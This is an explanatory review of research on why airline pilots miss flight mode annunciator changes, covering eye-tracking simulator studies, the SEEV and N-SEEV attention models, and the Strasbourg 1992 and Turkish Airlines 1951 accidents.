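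Experienced pilots can handle these modes well when they know what should come next. Mumaw and colleagues interviewed ten of them about difficult situations and worked through a similar case, in which a controller keeps the aircraft at cruise altitude beyond the top of descent. A skilled pilot expects VNAV ALT to change to VNAV SPD when the descent starts, because the aircraft is above its path, and then to VNAV PTH as the aircraft gets back to the path. A glance at the FMA to confirm each change is useful because the pilot already knows which label should appear.

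### Not looking, not taking in and not understanding

The MIT experiment could not separate three explanations for a late reaction, and any of them could apply to a pilot who left the aircraft in VNAV ALT:

- **Not looking.** The pilot's gaze never rested on the label.
- **Looking without taking in.** The gaze rested on the label, but the pilot could not have said a moment later which mode it named. The pilot may have been listening to the radio, or may have registered "VNAV" and no more.
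- **Taking in without understanding.** The pilot knew the aircraft was in VNAV ALT and still expected it to descend by itself.

Measurements other than the pilot's performance can tell them apart, at least in principle.

| What went wrong | Eye tracker | Pilot's answer if asked during the cruise which mode is on | Pilot's account of what VNAV ALT does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking | No fixation on the label | Probably wrong | Right or wrong |
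| Looking without taking in | Fixation | Probably wrong | Right or wrong |
| Taking in without understanding | Fixation | Right | Wrong |

The eye tracker is good at identifying pilots who did not look. A pilot can notice movement from the corner of the eye, but is unlikely to read small letters that way. The study is therefore solid evidence that pilots often do not look within 20 seconds of a routine mode change. Not looking can explain at most seven of the 16 failures in the VNAV ALT event, and fewer if some of those seven pilots looked while the data were missing. The other nine had looked, so a rule requiring them to look at the FMA would not have been enough.

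It is much harder to divide those nine between the two remaining explanations, because the researchers did not stop the flight to ask which mode was showing. Mumaw and Billman accept that the pilots may have been unaware of the particular VNAV mode, or may have been aware of it but not known what it would do.

The team mainly used the test of mental models to narrow this down. It included questions about how each VNAV mode behaves, to check whether pilots knew enough to act on a label they had read. The researchers concluded that gaps in this knowledge contributed to the failures. Mumaw and Billman give no scores, so their account does not show how many of the nine pilots could explain VNAV ALT.

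Even with the scores, the test could not fully separate pilots who missed the VNAV ALT label from those who did not understand it. A pilot who explained VNAV ALT correctly but had not acted on it probably never took in the label, or took it in and forgot. A pilot who explained it wrongly might have had either problem or both, because someone who does not know that VNAV ALT matters has little reason to read the last three letters. The pilots also answered after the flight, when most had just seen the aircraft fly past its top of descent, and some could have worked out the right answer from that.

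The same uncertainty applies to the 30 occasions on which pilots looked at a false label without objecting, and a pilot may also have understood that the label was false and chosen not to speak. For ordinary mode changes, the data show only whether pilots looked at the label. When a correct label called for no action, pilots had no reason to do or say anything that would show whether they had read it.

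Mumaw and Billman describe briefly hiding the displays during the flight and asking the pilot what they showed, a method that could separate the second failure from the third. Pilots who expect such questions may start checking the FMA to answer them, so Mumaw and Billman prefer to build the questions into the crew's normal work where possible. They consider a correct and timely control action perhaps the best evidence that a pilot was paying attention, and four of the 20 pilots met that standard in the VNAV ALT event.

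## Do other eye-tracking studies agree, and what can eye data not show?

Most other eye-tracking studies of airline pilots measured how much of their viewing time pilots spent on the FMA, but did not check whether they looked at it after particular mode changes. Their viewing-time results broadly agree with those of the 747-400 study, in which pilots spent 2 percent of their viewing time on the FMA during an automated approach.

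A 2020 review by Mumaw and colleagues gathered results from studies of qualified airline pilots in realistic simulators. Huettig, Anders and Tautz (1999) and Anders (2001) used an Airbus A330 simulator, and Lefrancois and colleagues (2016 and 2018) used an A320 simulator. In *Pilot Flying vs. Pilot Monitoring during the approach phase*, Reynal, Colineaux and colleagues (2016) recorded eight crews over 32 approaches, with four crews in a Boeing 777 simulator and four in an A330 simulator.

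| Study | Aircraft | Phase of flight | Pilots tracked | FMA dwell share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huettig and colleagues | A330 | Automated approach | 1 pilot flying | 2 |
| Anders | A330 | Automated approach | 8 crews | 3 (pilot flying) |
| Reynal and colleagues | 777, A330 | Automated approach | 8 crews | 5 (pilot flying), 4 (pilot monitoring) |
| Lefrancois and colleagues, 2018 | A320 | Automated approach | 6 crews | 2 (both pilots) |
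| Lefrancois and colleagues, 2018 | A320 | Takeoff | 10 crews | 4 (pilot flying), 3 (pilot monitoring) |
| Lefrancois and colleagues, 2016 | A320 | Approach flown by hand | 4 pilots flying | 1 |
| Lefrancois and colleagues, 2018 | A320 | Go-around | 5 crews | 16 (both pilots) |

Some of these rows are weak evidence. The 1999 figure comes from a single pilot, and Anders worked on both A330 studies, so they are not fully independent. Mumaw and colleagues list ten crews for every phase of the 2018 A320 study, but according to Sarter, only six flew the automated approach and only five flew a go-around.

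The lowest share, 1 percent, comes from the four most accurate pilots in a group that flew the approach by hand with the flight director and autothrust off. With those systems off, the FMA displayed little useful information, so ignoring it was probably sensible.

### Why a small share proves little

In a ten-minute approach with ten mode changes, a pilot who looks at each new label for half a second as soon as it appears spends five seconds on the FMA. This pilot misses no changes but has a dwell share of 0.8 percent, lower than any figure in the table. Another pilot could spend 30 seconds on the FMA, a share of 5 percent, and not look at it for the first 20 seconds after each change.

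The low shares therefore neither confirm nor contradict the 747-400 team's finding that pilots often fail to look after a change.

### The go-around

When the crew abandons the landing and climbs away, the thrust, vertical and lateral modes can all change quickly, and the pilots need to know that the automation is now commanding a climb. If the manoeuvre takes about 75 seconds, 16 percent of that time is 12 seconds on the FMA, or 24 half-second glances. So pilots look at the FMA a great deal when they have a reason to, and the low shares in other phases may partly reflect how rarely they expect it to change. But the 16 percent figure comes from only five crews and could easily reflect one airline's habits.

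A French study of the same manoeuvre produced a very different result. Dehais, Behrend and colleagues (2017), in *Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring's Aircraft State Awareness During Go-Around Execution*, tracked the eye movements of both pilots in 12 crews, seven in a 777 and five in an A330. The crews flew a night approach to Lyon by hand. When they were less than 200 feet above the ground, the controller reported traffic on the runway and ordered a go-around with a different heading and a lower altitude than the published procedure. The researchers divided the flight deck into 14 areas and analysed the six that received more than 5 percent of viewing time in at least one condition. The FMA was not one of the six, so its average share was presumably 5 percent or less for both pilots.

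The French crews had more urgent things to look at. The pilots flying spent about half their time looking at the attitude indicator, which shows the flight director's steering cues. The pilots monitoring spent 13 percent of theirs looking at the control panel, where they had to enter the new instructions. Only three crews read the clearance back correctly on the first attempt. Sarter describes a later go-around in the same French research programme, in which crews flew the published procedure on autopilot. There, the pilots flying looked less at the attitude indicator and more at airspeed, the navigation display and the FMA. Workload may therefore explain much of the gap between the French and A320 figures, although the two studies also differed in aircraft, crews and equipment.

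Six of the 12 French crews strayed from their assigned heading or altitude, mostly after mistakes with the control panel. In one crew, the pilot monitoring announced a heading of 340 degrees but dialled in 240. That pilot then looked at the FMA, followed by the airspeed and flaps, while the pilot flying followed the flight director for 11 seconds without noticing the error. The aircraft went 40 degrees off its heading. The FMA shows the mode but not the selected heading, so it would not have revealed this mistake.

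### Frequent glances, but not after changes

Two experiments at NASA's Langley Research Center used a simulator with displays modelled on the Boeing 787's. In the first, in 2013, ten crews flew more than 230 approaches. Dill and Young, in *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, found that at least one of the two pilots was looking at the FMA for about 12 percent of an average flight. This figure combines both pilots' viewing time, so it is closer to the other studies' figures than it appears. Two pilots who each looked at the FMA for 6 percent of a flight would reach 12 percent if they never looked at the same time.

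The pilots looked at the FMA surprisingly often. On average, the pilot flying looked every 9.5 seconds and the pilot monitoring every 4.1 seconds. The 12 percent figure implies that the pilot monitoring's glances averaged about half a second or less. If looks came at random at these rates, a pilot flying would go 10 seconds without one about 35 percent of the time, and a pilot monitoring about 9 percent. In the 747-400 study, pilots did not look within 10 seconds after 45 to 62 percent of mode changes.

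Either the Langley crews checked the FMA much more often or the Langley equipment used a looser criterion for a look. Dill and Young attributed some of the longest looks to calibration errors, so the second explanation is plausible.

Dill and Young compared the FMA's share of pilots' viewing time over whole flights with its share from five seconds before each autopilot mode change to five seconds after. The pilots looked at the FMA slightly less around the changes. Dill and Young concluded that pilots could easily miss a change and that more noticeable signals might be needed. They did not report how many mode changes the pilots missed.

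That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Half of each ten-second period came before the change, when there was nothing new to see. If the pilot made the change manually, they were probably looking at the control panel to find the button. Still, the share did not rise, as it should have if new labels drew the eye strongly.

### How many studies timed the looks?

The review by Mumaw and colleagues includes one study comparable to the 747-400 study. Björklund and colleagues (2006) measured how long pilots in a 737 simulator took to look at each mode change and found that, in about 40 percent of cases, they did not look within 20 seconds of the change.

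The second Langley experiment adds a third set of timings, but only for one abnormal event. In *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data During Conditions Conducive to Loss of Airplane State*, Dill, Young and colleagues describe how eleven crews responded in 2016 when the radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, failed at about 1,600 feet on approach. The automation then acted as though the aircraft were landing. It held the engines at idle, and the FMA labels changed to IDLE and ROLLOUT FLARE.

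Eight of the 11 pilots flying looked at the FMA within five seconds. Five of the 11 pilots monitoring (45 percent) had still not looked after 18 seconds. That rate is close to the rates for ordinary changes, but with only 11 flights, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 17 to 77 percent. Looking promptly did not guarantee a prompt response, as several crews took 30 to 60 seconds to disconnect the automation. In one crew, the pilot flying glanced at the FMA, the pilot monitoring took 35 seconds to look, and neither mentioned the mode change on the audio recording.

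Newer studies have mostly addressed other questions. Sarter reviewed several published between 2021 and 2023 and does not say that any of them timed pilots' looks at mode changes. Zuo and colleagues (2023), for example, divided an A320 flight deck into 18 areas but treated each PFD as a single area, so their data cannot distinguish a look at the FMA from a look at the airspeed.

The often-repeated figure that pilots have missed roughly 30 to 40 percent of routine mode changes after 20 seconds rests on two simulator studies from before 2007, with a total of 32 pilots.

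### Looking without knowing

Even a perfect eye tracker would record only where the eyes point. Mumaw and Billman note that a pilot looking at a label may be thinking about something else, such as a holiday.

In a small experiment by Diez and colleagues (2001), which Sarter summarises, five 777 pilots flew a desktop simulation of a 747-400. The researchers interrupted them six times and asked them to recall what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed and engine power well, but did much worse on the thrust and pitch labels of the FMA. They could say whether a mode was on but not which one, particularly with the VNAV modes.

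This supports the suspicion that some of the 747-400 pilots who left their aircraft in VNAV ALT read only "VNAV", although a pilot may also read the full label and then forget it. The pilots tended to look 200 to 300 milliseconds longer at the items they later recalled. That is a large difference when a typical glance may last half a second, and it suggests that pilots learn little from some of the very short glances that count as looks.

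The second Langley experiment shows that the problem extends beyond cryptic labels. While crews flew a holding pattern, Dill and colleagues disconnected the autothrottle and suppressed the warning tone. In one flight, the airspeed fell by 84 knots over about two minutes, while the pilot flying looked at the airspeed indicator nine times and the pilot monitoring seven times, for more than a second each time. Another crew lost less than nine knots after looking at the indicator five times in total.

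The first experiment found a similar result for traffic on the navigation display. Another aircraft moved into the crew's path in 28 flights. In 13 of them, the pilots either never mentioned it or did so only once it was visible on the runway. During the conflict, at least one pilot was looking at the display about 27 percent of the time. Dill and Young acknowledge that some crews may have thought the other aircraft was a normal part of the simulation, so some of the 13 may not have been failures to notice.

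### Knowing without looking

A pilot can also know the mode without looking at its label. Peripheral vision is little use for reading labels, but Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots can use it to follow moving indications, such as the airspeed and altitude tapes.

Pilots can also infer the mode from cues other than the FMA. In a descent to 6,000 feet, a pilot who sees the altitude approaching 6,000 and the rate of descent decreasing can infer that the automation has begun to level off, without reading ALT ACQ. A pilot who has just pressed the level change button, heard the engines go quiet and seen the nose drop has good reason to think the mode engaged.

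Pilots can infer a mode change from other instruments only when the new mode immediately changes what the aircraft does, which VNAV ALT did not do in the cruise. When pilots can safely infer a change this way, missing the label usually does little harm. Excluding these changes would lower the overall miss rate but would not make the remaining misses less serious.

### Are the published rates too high or too low?

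For the flights studied, only errors in the eye-tracking data can bias the rates as a measure of how often pilots fail to look at the annunciator. Several other problems arise if the rates are used to estimate how often pilots don't know the mode.

| Limitation | Likely effect on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| The tracker loses the gaze during a real look at the FMA | Too high |
| The tracker assigns a look at the attitude indicator to the FMA | Too low |
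| The pilot knows the mode from other instruments, or from having selected it | Too high, as a measure of not knowing |
| The pilot looks but does not take in or understand the label | Too low, as a measure of not knowing |
| The pilot is more careful than usual because researchers are watching | Too low for ordinary flights |
| The researchers pack an unusual number of problems into the flight | Probably too high for ordinary flights |
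| The study has few pilots, or uses an older aircraft | Could go either way |

Tracking errors matter more for the FMA than for larger displays. At a viewing distance of 75 centimetres, an error of one degree moves the recorded gaze by 1.3 centimetres, which can shift a look from a mode label to the attitude indicator below it. Vibration, glare, drooping eyelids and poor calibration add to the error. Mumaw and colleagues ask whether researchers should be more cautious about assigning looks to such small areas.

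Leaving out the mode changes for which tracking failed can still leave the results biased. Björklund and colleagues had usable data for 418 of 521 changes. If trackers tend to lose pilots who turn away to read a chart or reach for a switch, the missing fifth would include many changes when the pilot was not looking at the FMA, and the published rate of not looking would be too low.

A third or so is a reasonable estimate of how often the pilots in those two studies failed to look within 20 seconds, but it can't be converted into a rate of lost mode awareness. The false labels and the VNAV ALT event suggest that pilots often look without understanding the mode, at least in awkward situations. The estimate would also count any pilots who correctly inferred a routine change without looking, and no study has measured how often that happens.

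Both sets of routine timings also come from Boeing aircraft that use the green box. The Airbus studies in the 2020 review report only dwell shares, which cannot show whether Airbus crews look at new labels more reliably than Boeing crews do.

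## Why do pilots miss changes that are in plain view?

The FMA is straight ahead of each pilot, just above instruments that pilots look at constantly, and on Boeing aircraft the green box marks each new label. Psychologists have two main explanations for why pilots still miss changes. The first concerns how well displays attract the eye. The second is that pilots look for whatever they need to know at that moment, so a pilot who misunderstands what the automation is doing will often look in the wrong place.

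### The limits of sharp vision

People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues, in *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, put the area of sharpest vision within 2 degrees of that point and count everything beyond 5 degrees as peripheral. At a viewing distance of 75 centimetres, those angles are equivalent to 2.6 and 6.6 centimetres. The FMA is therefore somewhere near the start of a pilot's peripheral vision when they look at the middle of the attitude indicator, depending on screen size, and well into the periphery when they look at the navigation display.

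Colours are harder than movement to detect in peripheral vision. Imbert and colleagues cite research showing that people perceive green very poorly 30 degrees from the centre of vision, although they can still distinguish yellow well. A pilot typing on the FMS keypad, low between the seats, is probably looking at least that far from the FMA.

A new label also produces a brief flicker, which can catch the eye from a distance. But a pilot who blinks or looks away at that moment will miss it, and can then detect the change only by remembering the old label and comparing it with the new one. People are bad at such comparisons. Psychologists use the term "change blindness" for the failure to notice a change in a scene, sometimes a large one, when nothing draws attention to it as it happens.

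*Now you see it, now you don't* tested how well 18 pilots could spot a change in a flight display. They watched two versions of the display alternate, with a blank screen in between to hide the flicker, and had to find the one detail that differed. This took them about 20 seconds on average with a conventional display, and several seconds longer when the display had a computer-generated picture of the terrain behind the instruments. Captains were slower and made more errors than first officers. The blank screen made the task artificially hard, but these pilots also had an advantage over pilots in flight, because they knew that something had changed and had nothing to do but look for it.

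People can look straight at something and not notice it because their attention is on something else. This is called inattentional blindness, and it is more likely when the task is demanding or the event is unexpected. In their 2020 review, Mumaw and colleagues give the example of a pilot who checks that the flaps are at the expected setting and doesn't notice that they aren't. Inattentional blindness may also explain some of the cases in the 747-400 study where pilots said nothing about the false labels.

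Attention also lapses when nothing competes for it. Mumaw and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people got worse at a monitoring task within 15 minutes, and a 2015 study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots' minds wandered to unrelated matters. Casner and Schooler suggested that pilots may be able to keep their minds from wandering when they expect a short, important period of monitoring. Pilots can't prepare this way for an unexpected mode change.

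### Why the green box does not stand out

A new object that appears suddenly tends to attract attention, so the designers of the green box had some reason to expect pilots to notice it. Such objects attract attention less reliably when the viewer is concentrating on another task or another place. In their 2004 paper *Why Pilots Miss the Green Box*, Mark Nikolic, James Orr and Nadine Sarter investigated whether the rest of the display also matters.

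Participants in the experiment had to notice simulated FMA changes. According to Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, the experiment varied the display's clutter, its spatial layout and how much the change stood out. Imbert and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that a background of similar colour, or movement elsewhere on the screen, can weaken a signal.

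On a 737's PFD, the engaged mode labels are already green, so a green box around a new mode only adds more of the same colour. The airspeed and altitude tapes scroll on the same screen during every climb and descent. Many automatic mode changes come just as the aircraft starts to level off or descend, so the box often appears while the tapes are speeding up or slowing down and the pilot has good reason to watch them instead.

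This simulation was simpler than the one in the 747-400 study, so it is better evidence of what weakens the signal than of how often airline pilots miss it. But it fits the finding that the 747-400 pilots looked at unexpected changes hardly more often than they would have by chance.

### The SEEV model

The colour and position of a signal cannot be the whole explanation, because pilots also choose where to look. As Jarvis (2017) puts it, displays attract a pilot's attention and the pilot also directs it. The SEEV model, which Christopher Wickens and others have been developing since 2001, combines the two in one formula. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give it as:

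P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(AOI) is the probability that the person looks next at a particular area of interest. The capital letters describe the display and the situation, and the lower-case letters are weights that set how much each factor counts. MIDAS, NASA software that simulates a person working with equipment, assigns numbers to the four factors as follows.

- Salience (S) is how strongly an event stands out. A change that adds no brightness scores 1, a change that adds brightness scores 2, one that also involves a change of position scores 3, and flashing scores 4.
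- Effort (EF) is the work of moving the gaze to the area, and it is the only factor that the formula subtracts. MIDAS takes the angle from the current point of gaze and divides it by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1.
- Expectancy (EX) is how often the area shows something new. The analyst rates it as none, low, moderate or high, which become 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1. An altimeter that unwinds at a constant rate during a descent scores low, because the pilot can predict the reading.
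- Value (V) is how much the information matters. The analyst multiplies the importance of each task by the area's relevance to that task and adds up the results. In one example from Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading 0.2. The front window then has a value of 0.5, compared with 0.08 for the PFD.

Suppose a pilot is looking at the navigation display when VNAV PTH unexpectedly changes to VNAV SPD. The table compares four places where the pilot might look next. All its numbers are illustrative. Salience has a weight of 0.1 because it is scored on a longer scale than the other factors, which each have a weight of 1.

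| Area | Salience × 0.1 | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude indicator | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.20 |
| Altitude | 0 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| Airspeed | 0 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| FMA with new green box | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The simplest way to turn these scores into probabilities is to divide each by their total, 2.74. This gives the FMA just under a 4 percent chance of receiving the next look. The box adds 0.2 to the FMA's score, but the effort of looking up cancels that increase.

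### From looking to noticing

An extension of SEEV called N-SEEV (the N is for noticing) predicts how long a person takes to notice an event. The model moves a simulated eye around the flight deck according to SEEV, makes the event appear, and records the time until the eye lands on it. That time depends partly on how far the eye is from the event when it appears, so many repetitions produce a spread of times. If the eye doesn't reach the event within a set limit, the model counts the event as missed.

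The usual settings are two fixations per second and a limit of 7.5 seconds, which allow 15 fixations. If the probability in the example stayed just under 4 percent for each fixation, the pilot would miss the change about 57 percent of the time, although the real program recalculates the probability after every eye movement. A flashing label with a salience of 4 would cut the miss rate to about 20 percent. Raising the value of the FMA from 0.1 to 0.3 would have the same effect, because the formula adds the factors together. Raising expectancy from none to low would cut the miss rate to about 10 percent.

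*NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) reported a correlation of 0.85 between SEEV's predictions and the way pilots in the 747-400 study divided their viewing time. N-SEEV's predictions of noticing times and accuracy correlated at above 0.95 with the results of the experiment by Nikolic, Orr and Sarter.

The first figure concerns the share of time pilots spent looking at each area, not whether they looked after a particular change. The second is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers ran the model repeatedly to find the settings that best fitted those same results. The 7.5-second limit also fits poorly with the 747-400 data, because pilots sometimes first looked at a new label more than 10 seconds after it appeared, which would count as a miss in N-SEEV.

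### Missed events in 25 simulator studies

In a broader test, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) pooled results from experiments in realistic flight simulators in which researchers recorded whether pilots noticed an unexpected event. Their meta-analysis, *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, found 34 such experiments and could use 25. The events included another aircraft on the runway, a radio tower in the flight path, a warning light and a severe weather alert. None of the events they list was a mode change, so the results apply to the FMA only by analogy.

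Pilots missed 32 percent of the events overall. Wickens and colleagues distinguished the first surprise in an experiment, which they called a "black swan", from later ones, when the pilot already knew that odd things could happen.

| Where the event appeared | First surprise (percent missed) | Later surprises (percent missed) | All (percent missed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50 | 23 | 29 |
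| In the cockpit | 41 | 41 | 39 |

(The last column includes some studies that did not separate first surprises from later ones, which is why 39 is lower than both figures beside it.)

A previous surprise more than halved the rate at which pilots missed events outside the window, but it made no difference for events in the cockpit, where the FMA is. Wickens and colleagues had not expected this and suspected that the groups of studies differed in other ways. For example, many of the first surprises outside the window came in experiments with a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the flight path as a tunnel. Pilots missed 55 percent of first surprises outside with this display, compared with 33 percent without it.

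The cockpit result is only weak evidence against SEEV. A pilot who has already met one surprise may be more suspicious in general without having any reason to expect a particular warning light. In the 747-400 study, pilots did miss somewhat fewer of the automatic changes that they could anticipate. The effect of location is also less certain than it appears in the table. The team's conference paper from the same year reported miss rates of 55 percent outside and 19 percent in the cockpit, the reverse of the order in the table.

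The researchers then set up N-SEEV to imitate six conditions from the meta-analysis and ran each one 1,000 times. All six predicted miss rates were within 14 percentage points of the observed ones, and four were within 7. The correlation was 0.73, but with only six points the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.97. Wickens and colleagues had also picked conditions that already showed clear differences, and they acknowledge that their only firm basis for the 7.5-second limit was that it gave the best fit, including to the meta-analysis itself. The model gets the rough size of the problem right, but it has not yet passed a demanding test, and none of the six simulated conditions placed the event on the FMA.

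### Looking for an answer

Mumaw and colleagues accept that models such as SEEV predict eye movements fairly accurately, but argue that they leave out most of what matters in an airliner. Early versions of these models described people watching a few dials for deviations, but an airline pilot has many more displays, uses the autopilot for most of the flight and has other work to do.

They also point out that three of the four factors in SEEV do little to distinguish one part of a modern flight deck from another. The instruments that change fastest are mostly straight ahead of the pilot, so expectancy and effort tend to favour the same places. Apart from a few alerts, nothing on the displays is much more salient than anything else. The fourth factor, value, comes from the pilot, and SEEV does little to explain how a pilot decides what is valuable.

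Mumaw and colleagues' own account starts with the pilot's understanding of the current flight, which they call a situation model. It combines fresh information with the pilot's mental models of systems such as VNAV. When the pilot notices a gap or an inconsistency, they use the situation model to work out which display could resolve it and what that display should show. The pilot then looks, compares the reading with the expected one, and updates the model. Mumaw and colleagues call this process sense-making. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's definition of monitoring, which Sarter adopted, also includes comparing the displayed modes with the expected ones.

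In this account, a gap in a pilot's mental model affects both where the pilot looks and how the pilot interprets the label. In one situation that Mumaw and colleagues discussed with experienced pilots, a controller shortens the route, leaving the aircraft fewer miles in which to lose the same height. One option is flight level change, but the pilot then has to make sure that the thrust is at idle and that the autothrottle has not gone into HOLD at a higher setting. A pilot who knows this has a reason to look at the autothrottle label. One who doesn't may stop after checking that the right pitch mode has engaged, and then wonder why the aircraft is descending so slowly.

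A wrong mental model can also keep a pilot from looking at the annunciator at all. When something goes wrong, the pilot may look for causes that fit the same wrong model. Some pilots in the MIT experiment did this when they asked for speed brakes.

The differences between pilots may be the best support in the eye-tracking data. Mumaw and colleagues report that pilots in the same study sometimes differed by a factor of two or more in the share of time they spent looking at an instrument. The displays had the same colours, positions and rates of change for every pilot, so much of the difference presumably came from the pilots themselves. But it could reflect habit or tracking errors as well as knowledge.

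There is little direct evidence that better knowledge of the modes makes pilots look at the FMA more often. The published accounts of the 747-400 study do not report whether the pilots who understood the modes best were the ones who looked at the FMA after a change. The interviews with skilled pilots show how they think they monitor, which may not exactly match what they do.

Sense-making can also explain almost any pattern of looking. When pilots in the 747-400 study did not check a change they had made themselves, the explanation could be that they felt sure of the new mode and had no gap in their understanding to fill. If they had checked every time, it could equally be that they had a clear expectation and wanted to confirm it. SEEV is easier to prove wrong, at least when the analyst sets its numbers in advance.

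### Where the two accounts predict different remedies

The accounts overlap, since SEEV includes value as a factor and Mumaw and colleagues do not deny that some signals are easier to see than others. They differ mainly on which factor is worth changing.

If salience and effort are the main problem, the display should change. Steelman-Allen (2011), in *Modeling the control of visual attention in complex workspaces*, recommended putting critical but unexpected alerts close to the display the person is using most, and away from anything that moves. The FMA is reasonably close to the display pilots use most, but it is also near things that move. Making the label flash should also help pilots, whether or not they know the modes well. But Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, warn that salience alone does not guarantee that a person will notice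 an alert, because the task and the surrounding display also matter.

If pilots mainly have trouble making sense of mode changes, a more noticeable box will make them look more often but won't help them understand much more. A flashing VNAV ALT label might have caught a pilot's eye during the cruise, but a pilot who did not know what the mode would do at the top of descent could still have gone back to other work.

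Mumaw and colleagues therefore favour teaching pilots how the modes behave, and they identify value as the only SEEV factor that training can address. They expect little from telling pilots to be more vigilant. SEEV offers more support for telling pilots to check the FMA more often, provided that the instruction raises the value they place on the FMA, because every extra look is another chance to catch a change.

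The two accounts also use "expectancy" differently, so they make different predictions about when pilots will look at the FMA. In SEEV, expectancy is normally the rate at which an area changes. Teaching a pilot when ALT ACQ appears does not make the label change more often, so the model predicts no extra looks unless the analyst raises one of its numbers by hand. Mumaw and colleagues would predict that a pilot taught this will look at the FMA as the aircraft nears 6,000 feet, and perhaps no more than before during the rest of the descent. Researchers could check this by using an eye tracker to compare trained and untrained pilots in the few seconds around the change, where the groups could differ even if their dwell shares for the whole flight were the same.

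## What part have missed mode changes played in accidents?

The flight data recorder stores the modes and the aircraft's path, and the voice recorder stores what the pilots said. From these, accident investigators can usually work out which mode label was displayed and for how long. They cannot tell whether anyone looked at it, because accident crews do not wear eye trackers.

### Strasbourg, 1992

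On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg at night hit a wooded mountainside, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The crew had planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended far more steeply, at about 3,300 feet per minute. The control panel showed both settings as the same two digits. The French commission of inquiry suspected that the crew had entered the angle while the automation was in vertical speed mode, but it could not prove this or rule out that they had set the wrong value.

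If the commission was right, the FMA showed V/S instead of FPA for just under a minute. The instruments also showed the high descent rate, but the ground was dark and the aircraft had no system to warn the crew that they were nearing the ground.

There may have been no mode change for the crew to miss. If they forgot to switch from vertical speed to flight path angle, the FMA would have kept showing V/S instead of FPA, and that would have been its only clue to the error. The MIT experiment suggests that a crew could easily overlook this.

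### Turkish Airlines flight 1951, 2009

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 stalled on its approach to Amsterdam and crashed into a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The first officer was flying under the captain's instruction, and a third pilot sat behind them as a safety observer. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) reconstructs what the automation did:

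1. The left radio (or radar) altimeter gave a reading of −8 feet. The right one was correct, but the autothrottle uses the left one unless that system registers a fault, and it registered none.
2. Air traffic control brought the aircraft onto its final approach course close to the runway and still at 2,000 feet, above the glide slope. To get down to the glide slope, the crew selected vertical speed mode.
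3. Leaving altitude hold met the last condition for "retard flare", a mode that closes the throttles just before touchdown, normally below 27 feet. The autothrottle label changed from MCP SPD to RETARD and the engines went to idle.
4. The right autopilot, which had the correct height, kept the aircraft on the glide slope. As the speed fell, it had to raise the nose further and further to do so.

The timeline below combines times and speeds from the Board with those in Dekker's human factors study of the accident. RETARD stayed on the FMA from the first row to the last.

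| Seconds before stall warning | Event | Airspeed (knots) | Selected speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | Crew select vertical speed at 2,000 feet, and RETARD appears a second later | 168 | 160 |
| 61 | Aircraft reaches the glide slope at about 1,300 feet | 169 | 160 |
| 43 | Captain calls 1,000 feet | 160 | 160 |
| 37 | Crew select landing flaps and, soon afterwards, a lower speed | falling | 144 |
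| 24 | Speed drops below the selected value at about 750 feet | 144 | 144 |
| 9 | Frame around the airspeed figure turns amber and flashes | 126 | 144 |
| 0 | Control columns shake to warn of a stall, at about 460 feet | 107 | 144 |

For most of this time, the aircraft did what the crew wanted. It had to descend and slow down at the same time, which required idle thrust. Dekker divides about 100 seconds of speed loss into 70 that matched the crew's expectations and 30 that did not. The Board divides it into 75 and 25. The recorded times are 70 and 24 seconds, so the two accounts differ only in rounding.

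Dekker argues that in the last part of the flight, the crew had to notice that two expected changes had not happened. The aircraft did not stop slowing down, and the autothrottle label did not change from RETARD to ARM the way it does in an ordinary idle descent. A missing change is hard to notice because it is changes that attract attention, and a speed that keeps falling after it should have levelled off looks the same as it did a moment earlier.

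The crew was also busy. The pilots were running the landing checklist for almost exactly the period in which the speed was too low, and it drew their attention to the flap lever, speed brake, landing gear lights and light switches. Dekker found that a pilot in the left seat might well hold the checklist card where it blocked the view of the PFD. The observer was telling the cabin crew to sit down. Yet the captain also called out 500 feet, a figure shown on the same display as the airspeed. The Board noted that the airspeed was then about 125 knots, 19 below the selected value.

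The non-event argument fits the speed better than the mode label. In vertical speed mode, and later on the glide slope, the autothrottle mode should have been MCP SPD throughout, so the crew had no reason to expect ARM. The FMA had been wrong since RETARD replaced MCP SPD, and that replacement was an ordinary visible change. A crew would have waited for ARM only if they had read RETARD and taken it for the harmless kind.

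They could easily have made that mistake. The 737 shows the same word in a level change descent, where idle thrust is normal, and the automation had entered that mode about five minutes earlier. Dekker doubts that a first officer on his 17th flight in the 737 would have remembered that vertical speed mode goes with MCP SPD. The captain had less excuse, since he had nearly 11,000 hours on the type and had probably selected the mode himself.

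It is also uncertain whether all three pilots missed the label. About 22 seconds after RETARD appeared, the observer told the captain that they had a radio altimeter failure. Dekker thinks the −8 on the captain's display may have prompted the remark, but that RETARD is another possibility. The captain acknowledged the remark and carried on. He had some reason to, because Boeing's manuals implied that a crew using the right autopilot was protected from a fault on the left side, and did not mention that the autothrottle still took its height from the left altimeter.

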